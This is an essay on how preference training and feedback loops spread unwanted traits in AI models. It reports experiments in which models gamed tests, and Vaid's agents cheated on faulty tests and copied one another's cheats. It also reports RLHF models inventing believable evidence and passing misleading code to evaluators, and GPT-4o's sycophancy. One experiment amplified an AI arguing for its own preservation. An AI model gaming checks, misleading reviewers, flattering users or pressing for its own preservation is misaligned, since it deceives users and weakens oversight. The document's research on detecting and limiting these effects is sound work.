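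A developer's main reward doesn't necessarily favour flattery. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit flattery. Selecting answers this way didn't increase flattery much, but it didn't reduce it either. A reward like that wouldn't push a model towards flattery, but it might do little to counteract a thumbs-up reward added alongside it.

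This suggests using a thumbs-down to find answers that someone should inspect, but treating a thumbs-up as weak evidence of quality when users can't check the answer or would like it to be true.

### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and take its testers' impressions more seriously. It also promised to open an "alpha" phase to volunteers, offer a choice of personalities, and announce even subtle updates.

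The best evidence that OpenAI followed through is its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests with real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These tests measured flattery directly, which is an improvement on A/B tests that measure only user approval.

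However, OpenAI doesn't say whether the graders that measured these drops were independent of the one that supplied the reward. If they were similar, the company may have repeated its earlier mistake in a milder form, since a model trained to satisfy a grader will score well with that grader. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, warns that in the long run training against visible flattery may teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice, though it accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement for now.

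OpenAI kept some of its other promises. Users could choose between personalities, which later included the Nerdy one behind the goblins. When the company made GPT-5 slightly warmer, it announced the change and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update for which the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created new evaluation sets. The company reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for handling distress.

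Evidence for the promises about decisions is harder to find. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said how it now weights long-term satisfaction, or whether testers' doubts have since stopped a launch despite good metrics. The commercial pressure also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with people. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

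## Can a loop start when reviewers judge honestly?

Unintended traits can spread even if no reviewer rushes, cheats or misreports anything. Users rewarded GPT-4o's flattery because many of them enjoyed it. A trait that reviewers don't care about can also spread if it accompanies a quality they like. A comparison doesn't record why an answer won, so training rewards both.

Suppose every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, and reviewers always pick the correct one. They are indifferent to layout, but 60% of correct answers use bullet points, compared with 40% of incorrect ones. Only the correct answer has bullet points in 36% of pairs, and only the incorrect answer has them in 16%. When just one answer has bullet points, that answer therefore wins 69% of the time (36 out of 52), which is more than the 62% that let praise take over in the earlier example.

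If the developer retrains directly on the chosen answers, the share of answers with bullet points stops growing by itself once the incorrect answers have disappeared. At that point, 60% of the remaining answers have bullet points, and reviewers no longer favour bullet points, even by accident.

A reward model can remove that limit. It has to predict reviewers' choices from the text, and bullet points would add nothing to its predictions if it could always recognise a correct answer. Because it can't, giving them some credit improves the predictions. Reinforcement learning can then train the language model to get that credit by adding bullet points to any answer, right or wrong. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified class of models that standard preference training picks up irrelevant traits even with unlimited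 comparisons.

### A keyword that the judge disliked

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model in which they had deliberately created the correlation. When a prompt contained a certain common phrase, the model's better answers tended to mention "AI" repeatedly, while its worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers paired each prompt's top answer with its bottom one to make the preference data.

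When GPT-4.1 compared two answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41.21% of the preference pairs only the winner contained the keyword, and in 0.12% only the loser did, so the answer with the keyword won 99.7% of the pairs where just one answer had it. Human judges produced a similar result. When 20 people picked the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts, only the best answer had the keyword in 36.05% of cases, and only the worst had it in 1.31%.

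The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned the opposite preference to GPT-4.1's. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with the keyword "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%, and DPO had the same effect. Best-of-16 selection raised the share from 20% to 60%.

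To check that the correlation was responsible, the researchers built two more models in which it was weaker or absent.

| Quality of answers with the keyword | Pairs where only the winner has it | Pairs where only the loser has it | Mixed pairs the keyword wins | Effect of best-of-16 on the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 41.21% | 0.12% | 99.7% | Rises from 20% to 60% |
| Slightly better | 22.56% | 0.66% | 97.2% | Rises from 11% to 33% |
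| About the same | 5.74% | 9.21% | 38.4% | No increase |

The keyword stopped spreading when it no longer came with better answers, which is strong evidence that its correlation with quality drove its growth. The middle row is weaker evidence about ordinary models than it seems. The researchers call its correlation weak because the difference in quality was small, but answers with the keyword still won nearly every mixed pair. Pairing the best of four answers with the worst probably contributed, since it leaves out most close comparisons.

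GPT-4.1 rated the answers higher as the keyword spread, so the developer got the quality it wanted along with an unwanted habit. A habit of saying "AI" is merely annoying, but best-of-N also amplified all nine other traits the researchers tested, including promoting Nike, glorifying the military and arguing for the AI's own preservation.

### An unbiased reward model can still spread the trait

Using a reward model trained elsewhere does not necessarily prevent the problem. The researchers tried four public ones, all of which usually preferred the version without the keyword "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-N selection still made the keyword more common, because the model's answers containing it were better and the reward models scored them higher.

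This agrees with Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which a trait spreads if it correlates with high reward, whatever the reason. All four reward models would have passed a test that only added or removed the keyword. To predict the growth, an auditor would also have to score the model's own outputs. OpenAI's goblins may have spread this way, alongside playfulness.

The learned preference can also affect models without the correlation, though less strongly. When the researchers trained two ordinary models against reward models that had learned from the biased pairs, the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4% of answers in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. In a separate test with the original model, they mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data. When 5% of the pairs were biased, best-of-N amplified the keyword about as much as with the full biased dataset.

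### Detection and the cost of suppression

The researchers' detection method tests whether a model gives two distinct kinds of answer to the same prompt. It samples 512 answers, takes a language model's internal representation of each one, and checks whether these form two clusters, one with high rewards and one with low rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered model and 2 of 200 for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was the trigger for the behaviour, so the method could help an investigator who didn't already know the trigger.

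However, only 44% of the flagged prompts contained that phrase, and the method missed 44% of the prompts that did. A correlation like the one between correctness and bullet points would probably be even harder to find, since it wouldn't split the answers into two distinct groups.

Suppressing the keyword tended to lower answer quality. The researchers tested three reward models designed to resist misleading correlations. With WARM, the keyword still rose to 100% of answers, and the trained model's answers beat the original's more than 90% of the time. InfoRM and RRM kept the keyword to at most 59% and 67% of answers, but their win rates reached only 64% and 70%. Repeated RLHF with new comparisons had a similar drawback, because quality was also improving more slowly by the fifth round. Some loss of quality is hard to avoid if good answers without the trait are rare, since the reward model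 then has few examples that separate quality from the trait.

### How often does this happen naturally?

The researchers say it is an open question whether this emerges naturally. Ordinary preference data contains similar correlations, but those that have been measured are much weaker than theirs.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many public reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. To test whether people liked the traits themselves, the researchers also used counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in the trait under test. People preferred lists more strongly in these pairs than in the original data, so they seem to like lists for their own sake.

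Jargon looks more like a confound. Its link with human preference was weaker in the counterfactual pairs, but reward models trained on the original data favoured jargon much more often than people did. Perhaps real answers with jargon often come from a model that handles the subject better, and the reward models learned to give jargon itself higher scores. The people who judged the counterfactual pairs may also have had different tastes from those who labelled the original data.

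Other traits also come along with quality. *UNMASK* (2026) found that, in a benchmark for reward models, a teacherly opening predicted the preferred answer to maths questions, and section headers predicted it for factual ones. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on datasets meant to teach truthfulness, and the models tended to become politically left-leaning. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the styles of particular models.

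What a reward model learns also depends on where the comparisons come from. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva and colleagues) reports that Reddit users favour jokes and informality, while annotators in two other datasets mark them down. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a confound that arises when users rate answers to their own prompts, because what they want affects both what they ask and which answers they choose. If programmers ask most of the coding questions and also like short answers, a reward model can't distinguish a preference for short answers to coding questions from programmers' general preference for short answers. Assigning prompts to reviewers at random would separate the two.

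The closest natural parallel to the "AI" experiment is the overuse of words such as "nuanced". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model continue scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words without preference training and 51.4 times with it. The first figure is about one occurrence in the whole sample, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but many other words showed the same pattern.

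Juzek and Ward then asked people to choose between abstracts of similar length and content, and people chose the one with more of these words 52.4% of the time. By the one-round formula, such a slight preference would need an optimisation pressure of about 46 to make a rare word 80 times as common, which is a lot for one round of training. In the real preference data, answers with these words may have been chosen more often than this because they were also better answers, or other parts of the training may have contributed. The experiment's own result may be confounded, because the model wrote each abstract separately and the versions with more of these words may have been better in other ways.

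So the conditions for a loop are common, but nobody has shown that an accidental correlation made a rare trait universal in a commercial model. With win rates like 54% or 65%, a trait should also spread much more slowly than in the "AI" experiment.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

In the cases so far, reviewers correctly picked the better answer, but the reward model learned the wrong reason for their choice. Honest reviewers can also pick the wrong answer because training has made it more persuasive.

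Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check answers that models gave before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work more often, including when it was wrong.

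| Task and training reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on public chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

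Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators in the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes on the model's answers from both before and after its training. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The model trained on the reading task invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The model trained on the programming task wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed more thorough ones.

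The cause is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reading experiment cut each passage to 482 tokens during training. They estimate that this left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable, and the reward model never received the passage. Training could therefore teach the model only to sound right. When they reran the original set-up, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

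Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They tested only the version with public chatbot votes and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the set-up had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

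Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long documents either. That reasonably describes work under a tight timer, like the Gemini rater's, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer.

The human results still show that people can become worse at spotting a model's errors after it trains on a flawed reward. But the results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model has the information it needs. They also cover only one round, since nobody trained another model on the evaluators' mistaken approvals.

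*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace scenario, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and technically true but misleading statements. Evaluators may have found this language convincing, or the language may have come with something else they liked.

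Correcting for a confound won't help if reviewers can't recognise the better answer. Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs of equally good answers to the training data, so that the reward model learns not to credit traits that differ between them. But someone has to decide that the answers are equally good, and according to a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the method can't go beyond what looks good to the most careful reviewers available.

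## When does a loop persist, and when does it die out?

In the praise example, reviewers' 62% preference for praise raised the share of answers containing it from 1% to nearly half in 20 rounds. Each model trained only on its predecessor's winning answers. Real training sets usually also contain fresh data, which neither the model nor its predecessors produced, such as text written by people. Fresh data pulls the share of praise back towards its level in that data, so praise spreads only if the reviewers' preference outweighs that pull.

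### The take-off threshold

Let s be the fraction of the training data that consists of the model's own winning answers, and q the category's share of the fresh data. As before, p is the category's current share and w is how often it wins a mixed pair. The share equation becomes

next share = s × [p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)] + (1 − s) × q

While the category is rare, the part in square brackets is about 2wp. Each round therefore multiplies the category's existing share by about 2ws, and the fresh data adds a small constant amount. If 2ws is below 1, the category's share stays fairly close to its share of the fresh data, or the category dies out if the fresh data contains none of it. If 2ws is above 1, its share grows each round.

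The table applies this to the praise example, with w = 0.62. It illustrates the equation and doesn't describe any real model.

| Curated share of training data (s) | 2ws | Final share of praise if 1% of fresh data has it | Final share if no fresh data has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 1.3% | 0% |
| 70% | 0.87 | 2.2% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.99 | 8.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 1.12 | 55% | 54% |
| 95% | 1.18 | 78% | 78% |
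| 100% | 1.24 | 100% | 100% |

The threshold is a curated share of s = 81%. Raising the share from 50% to 70% would make little difference, but raising it from 80% to 90% would eventually put praise in more than half of all answers. Removing praise from the fresh data would barely help at that point, because the loop can sustain the habit by itself. Praise would spread slowly, though. At s = 90%, it reaches only 13% of answers after 20 rounds, compared with 46% when there is no fresh data.

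It's hard to estimate s for a real assistant. People may have written most of the text in its initial training, while its later fine-tuning relies heavily on model outputs. Fine-tuning has a large effect on style for the amount of data it uses, so a simple count of documents would probably make the loop look weaker than it is.

### How much fresh data is enough?

Since w can't exceed 1, 2ws stays below 1 whenever curated outputs make up less than half of the data. When reviewers compare answers in pairs, a majority of fresh data therefore prevents take-off however much they like the category. Ferbach and colleagues proved a more general guarantee for reviewers who choose among K candidates. If s is below 1/K, the model stays within a fixed distance of the fresh data for good. The reasoning is that selection can multiply an output's share by at most K per round, so the final share can't exceed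 the share in the fresh data by more than a factor of

(1 − s) / (1 − Ks)

With pairs and one-third curated data, that factor is 2. For a service that shows four pictures at a time, the guarantee holds only if curated pictures make up less than a quarter of the data.

Even if reviewers' preferences stay the same, a loop takes off more easily when they choose from more candidates. For a reward difference that produces a 62% win rate in head-to-head comparisons, the threshold for take-off is 81% curated data when reviewers choose between two candidates, 71% with four, and 61% with a very large pool.

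The guarantee is cautious. Ferbach and colleagues repeated their classifier-confidence experiment with one-third curated data and kept only one picture in 20, which probably put the experiment well outside the range that the guarantee covers. The class shares still stayed roughly equal. However, the average reward rose before it levelled off, so fresh data limits how far a model drifts but doesn't cancel the preference.

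Reviewers' tastes may also drift towards whatever the model produces, as Wei and colleagues assume. They gave simulated users an initial preference for aeroplanes and retrained an image generator on the pictures these users picked. Aeroplanes went from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. With 90% fresh data, all ten classes kept nearly equal shares whichever preference the users started with. The researchers' formula guarantees a single end state at these settings only if curated data makes up less than about one part in ten billion, so the experiment is much more encouraging than the proof.

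The choice of fresh data matters as well as the amount. With half of the data fresh and spread evenly over the classes, four classes that the users didn't favour fell from about 10% each to between 6% and 8%. When Wei and colleagues weighted the fresh data towards those four, all of them stayed above 8%, although only a third of the data was fresh.

Data that is new to a model can also carry a habit from another model. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on each other's outputs, such as an image generator and a captioning model. Under their assumptions, the pair settles into a stable state if both get enough real data in every round. But using more human-curated output for one model can leave it less aligned with its users in the long run, because the effect returns through the other model. A company that counts text from a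 competitor's chatbot as fresh data may therefore overestimate its protection.

### When someone tilts the choices on purpose

Fresh data reduces s without improving the reviewers' judgement. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* examines the effect of malicious choices. Its simulated users ranked the ten classes of CIFAR-10 pictures, with aeroplanes at the top. In each round the generator made 50,000 pictures, and 25,000 were used for retraining. An attacker, imagined as a competing company that pays people to use the service, could reverse the preference in 20% of the pairs.

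When the attacker picked those pairs at random, the generator still made a fair number of aeroplanes and cars, though results varied between runs. When an algorithm picked the pairs that would do the most damage, the generator mostly made the classes that users liked least, such as horses and ships. The same number of wrong labels had a very different effect because the targeted ones all pushed the generator in the same direction.

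The attack can be simple. One method reversed the pairs where users' preference was strongest, which are the most effective ones to corrupt because they have the most influence on a reward model. On a scale where equal shares of all classes would score 5.5, a round of honest choices averaged 6.36 and a round under this attack averaged 5.60, so the attack cancelled most of the gain.

The researchers then mixed in real pictures in various proportions. This moved the class shares towards those of the real pictures, but not towards what users preferred, because real pictures contain no information about users' preferences. The researchers conclude that limited real data doesn't defend against the attack, but that depends on the goal. The result would be a partial success for a company that only wanted to keep horses from crowding out the other classes, but a failure for one that wanted to give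 users more of what they like.

### Does a well-calibrated model keep the loop stable?

In some loops, the model amplifies the bias, not the reviewers. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photos of hospital workers in which nothing shows whether someone is a doctor or a nurse. If two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse", a model that always gives the most likely answer will label everyone a nurse. If people post those labels online and the next model trains on them, the bias grows. A model that answers "nurse" two-thirds of the time adds no bias, so the proportions stay the same.

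Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in the model's outputs is within a small error δ of the bias in its training data. Suppose that each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the bias can never move further from its original level than

δ × (m + k) / m

When models label 80% of the data, the error is at most five times that of a single round. This limit holds for any number of rounds, even though the models keep learning from one another.

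Three experiments mostly fit this account. In the first, half of the training pictures showed dogs, and the classifier was well calibrated. After 90 rounds, its share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the data was model-labelled, and by 0.3 points when 50% was.

The second used pictures of activities, such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were labelled as women. The first model applied that label 90% of the time. With an error that large, the limit gives no protection. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new data, and still 95% when people labelled half of it. The take-off threshold doesn't apply here, because the category was already common and the bias came from the model rather than from a reviewer choosing between pairs.

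In the third experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences, and Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled words roughly in proportion to their probabilities, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion over 13 rounds. When it searched for the single likeliest text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the predicted limit. They could bring that average down to 0.8 by training the model until it had nearly memorised its data, but this did much more harm than the extra quotation marks, raising the model's perplexity on new text from 32 to 599.

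A later test by Roe and colleagues is broadly consistent with this. With few examples, the outcome was erratic. A superstitious trait grew when the researchers used 24 examples to instil it in the first model, but almost disappeared when they used 26. Larger datasets kept traits steadier, as one would expect if more data makes copying more accurate.

However, calibration protects only against distortions that the model adds. If reviewers pick the praising answer 62% of the time, a perfectly calibrated model reproduces their preference for praise. Taori and Hashimoto's result is therefore much less reassuring about outputs that reviewers have chosen than about text that people post without selecting it.

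### Loops that correct their own errors

Retraining on a model's outputs can also make it better. Iterated RLHF repeats the whole RLHF process, with new comparisons of the latest outputs in each round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this on a 410-million-parameter language model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human reviewers. It supplied labels for 1,000 prompts per round, and its score counted as the true quality. Reward models up to a hundred times smaller learned from those labels and provided the training signal.

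In the first round, the language model learned to exploit the small reward model's mistakes, so its true score eventually turned negative as training pushed it further from its starting point. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive at the same distance, and the small reward model's scores had moved closer to the true ones. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant the researchers tried.

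The errors in this loop shrink because the new labels come from a source that doesn't share them. Responses that use a trick the small reward model overrates start losing their mixed pairs once the large one provides the labels, so w falls below one half. If the reviewers shared the error, w would stay above one half.

Changing the reviewers can therefore reverse a loop. Suppose the company in the praise example brings in new reviewers after round 20, when 46% of answers contain praise, and they choose the plain answer in 62% of mixed pairs. Even without fresh data, the share of answers containing praise falls to about 10% within eight rounds.

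The experiment by Wolf and colleagues is close to a best case, because the model that supplied the labels also defined true quality, so its labels were correct by definition. Companies have no such source of labels for helpfulness, and tired raters or users who enjoy flattery would be a poor substitute.

Accurate labels may not be enough to end a loop either. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that a language model influences its next reward model, because the reward model trains on its outputs. A reward model that is too simple to represent true quality must make errors, and the language model's current outputs help determine where. Ordinary training doesn't account for this influence. When the language model exploits an error, its outputs fill the next dataset, and retraining can reinforce the error. In their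 small-scale tests, this was particularly likely when the reward model couldn't represent true quality.

That collapse is possible but not inevitable. Wolf and colleagues didn't see it, although their reward models were tiny. Training on only the newest comparisons still beat a single round of RLHF. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, perhaps because the old ones still trained the reward model to give low scores to bad outputs that the language model no longer produced.

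### A loop without retraining

An output can influence later outputs even if nobody retrains the model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied teams of AI agents that solve programming problems and can read a shared record of one another's work. Each problem came with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited code tailored to the tests and required agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so agents that followed the instructions were rejected.

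Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. When the shared record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The check corresponds to the reviewer here, and the shared record to the training data. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, but 30 of 68 agents with an empty record also cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

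Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. One likely reason copying continued is that other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

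The habit of cheating did not last long outside its context. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The habit lasted longer within a single conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

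Susceptibility also depends on the model. Vaid used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna for most of the experiments, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The rates may be much lower on other kinds of tasks, because these were all programming problems in which honest work could not pass. It is still unknown whether a cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a later model's training data. If it did, this short-lived loop would be connected to the slower one that runs through retraining.

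### Conditions for a lasting loop

A loop is most likely to last when all of the following hold.

1. The reward gap lasts. Reviewers or the reward signal have to go on favouring the category as it becomes common. Without any selection, most of the traits that Roe and colleagues studied held steady or faded.

2. The model's outputs shape what comes next, and little else does. For pairwise choices, the threshold is 2ws = 1. Continuing from the previous model's weights also counts as reuse, because traits mostly stopped growing when Roe and colleagues restarted each cycle from the original model. For Vaid's agents, a shared file was enough.

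3. No independent measure feeds back into training. Wolf and colleagues' loop corrected itself because its labels came from a source that the language model hadn't learned to fool. The A/B test of GPT-4o offered no such correction, since it relied partly on the same kind of clicks as the training.

4. Reviewers share an error. Reversing 20% of choices at random did much less harm to the image generator than reversing a targeted 20%. Reviewers with consistently different tastes can even keep several kinds of output alive without fresh data, as Falahati and colleagues proved for large pools of candidates.

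5. Detection takes longer than a training cycle. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the source of the goblins. Late discovery is costly because some damage is hard to undo. When Wolf and colleagues continued training a model that had already over-optimised, better reward models failed to rescue it. Vaid found a similar effect of timing among agents. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it.

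## How can a metric be tested for validity?

No company has a source of accurate labels for helpfulness like the one that corrected Wolf and colleagues' loop. A company can still audit a metric's validity by collecting evidence from sources other than the metric and checking whether the scores track the target quality. Most of the ideas behind such audits come from psychology and education, where test scores have long affected people's lives.

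### Reliability and validity

A metric is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Raters who always pick the more confident answer are reliable, but their ratings don't measure accuracy.

Reliability is fairly easy to check by measuring twice, but validity is harder because nobody can look up the true helpfulness of an answer. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this problem for qualities such as anxiety, which no single observation defines. They called these qualities constructs. They proposed setting out a theory of how a construct relates to things people can observe, then checking whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. A theory of helpfulness might predict that people who get high-scoring answers finish more of their tasks and have to ask again less often.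 If they don't, either the metric or the theory is wrong, and it takes more evidence to find out which.

In 1959 Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske added a test that needs less theory. Different ways of measuring the same quality should agree, and measures of different qualities should not agree too closely. Suppose users and experts both rate 200 answers for helpfulness and warmth, and the users' helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.3 with the experts' but at 0.7 with the users' own warmth ratings. The users are then probably reporting how much they liked an answer, whichever quality the company asks them to rate.

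In a 1989 account that became a standard reference, Samuel Messick applied validity to the conclusions and decisions that people base on a score, so the same score can be valid for one use and not for another. He also distinguished two ways a metric can fail. It can leave out part of the quality it is meant to measure, like a reward model that can't check facts, or it can respond to something irrelevant, like a reward model that scores answers higher for using bullet points.

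### An exam nobody was coached for

In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised testing, warned that widespread use of a test would weaken the correlation between its scores and what it was supposed to measure. Researchers can check for this by giving pupils a second test of the same subject, one that nobody prepared them for.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, tested the validity of exam scores in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district had replaced its exam with a new one after 1986. In third-grade maths, the median school's score fell from 4.25 to 3.7 when the new exam arrived, then climbed to about 4.3 by 1990. These scores are grade equivalents, where 3.7 is average for a third-grader in spring and 0.1 is one month of school. The official results therefore appeared to show a full recovery.

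The researchers then gave the old exam to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.8, about four months below its result on the same exam in 1986. The pupils of 1986 had probably had some coaching for the old exam, which may have inflated their score too, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that children knew less maths in 1990.

The researchers also compared individual pupils' results on the district's exam with their results on a second test.

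| Second test | Maths, compared with the district's exam | Reading, compared with the district's exam |
|---|---|---|
| Another version of the same exam | no difference | 2 percentile points lower |
| The old exam | 16 points lower | 4 points lower |
| A new test with the same content but other question types | 15 points lower | 7 points lower |

The top row shows that lack of effort on a test that doesn't count can't explain the 15 or 16 points, because the children did just as well when the researchers gave them another version of the district's exam. The two versions agreed almost perfectly, yet both overstated how much maths the children knew, so reliability is weak evidence that a test is valid. The researchers had also tried out the new test in two other districts so that they could adjust for its harder question types.

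### The Kentucky comparison

The best-known case is Kentucky, which in the early 1990s began to reward and punish schools according to their scores on a new state test. The legislature required the test to follow the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with much lower stakes. Koretz (2015) points out in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* that this made NAEP an ideal audit test.

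After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 77% of the original group. Scores on NAEP hadn't risen, and Education Week (2008) reports that they fell slightly between 1992 and 1994. In maths, gains after three years were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

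Results on two tests can differ for reasons other than inflated scores, for instance because one test matches the curriculum better. Koretz argues that when both tests are meant to support the same conclusion about pupils, a large enough difference makes inflation the likely explanation. Kentucky meets this condition well because the state designed its test to match NAEP.

But the audit covered only those years. Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, and that the increase was statistically significant even after a researcher allowed for pupils with disabilities who were excluded from the test. So a failed audit means that the metric overstated progress over a certain period, but the schools may still have improved in other years.

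### How a score comes apart from its target

Koretz explains score inflation with two sets of weights. Each skill or habit that affects a score has a test weight, which is how much it affects the score, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters for the conclusion people want to draw from the score. Scores become inflated when teachers focus on skills or habits with a high test weight and a low inference weight.

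Teachers sometimes drop material that rarely comes up on the test. An eighth-grade standard in New York covered the use of percentages for tax, interest, commission and several other purposes. Over five years, 11 of the 12 test questions on this standard gave pupils a starting amount and a percentage, and asked for either the product or the new total. A class could therefore practise those two forms and skip the rest.

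Teachers can also coach pupils on features of a test that have nothing to do with the subject. Four of five seventh-grade questions on scientific notation asked which of four numbers was largest. A pupil can answer by picking the number with the biggest exponent, or the one with the biggest number in front if there's a tie, without knowing what an exponent is.

Reinforcement learning can produce both problems unintentionally. If a reward model can't check facts but rewards bullet points, accuracy has a low test weight and layout has a higher one, so training optimizes layout more than accuracy.

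A good validity result before training is weak evidence that the metric is still valid afterwards. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) credits Koretz and Hamilton with showing that validity evidence from low-stakes testing can't justify using a test to hold schools accountable. Similarly, even if a reward model's scores match people's judgements of ordinary answers, its developer still has to check the scores on answers from a model trained against it.

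### Auditing a reward model

An auditor of a reward model looks for traits that have a high test weight but deserve a low one. Bharadwaj and colleagues carried out the whole procedure in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

An audit has to start by identifying the quality the metric should measure, because a trait is suspect only in relation to that quality. A numbered list, for example, may help in a recipe but get in the way in a letter of condolence. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness as suspect traits, and picked 100 questions to suit each one. For vagueness, they used mostly scientific questions, where a vague answer is clearly worse. For sycophancy, they used questions that contain an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

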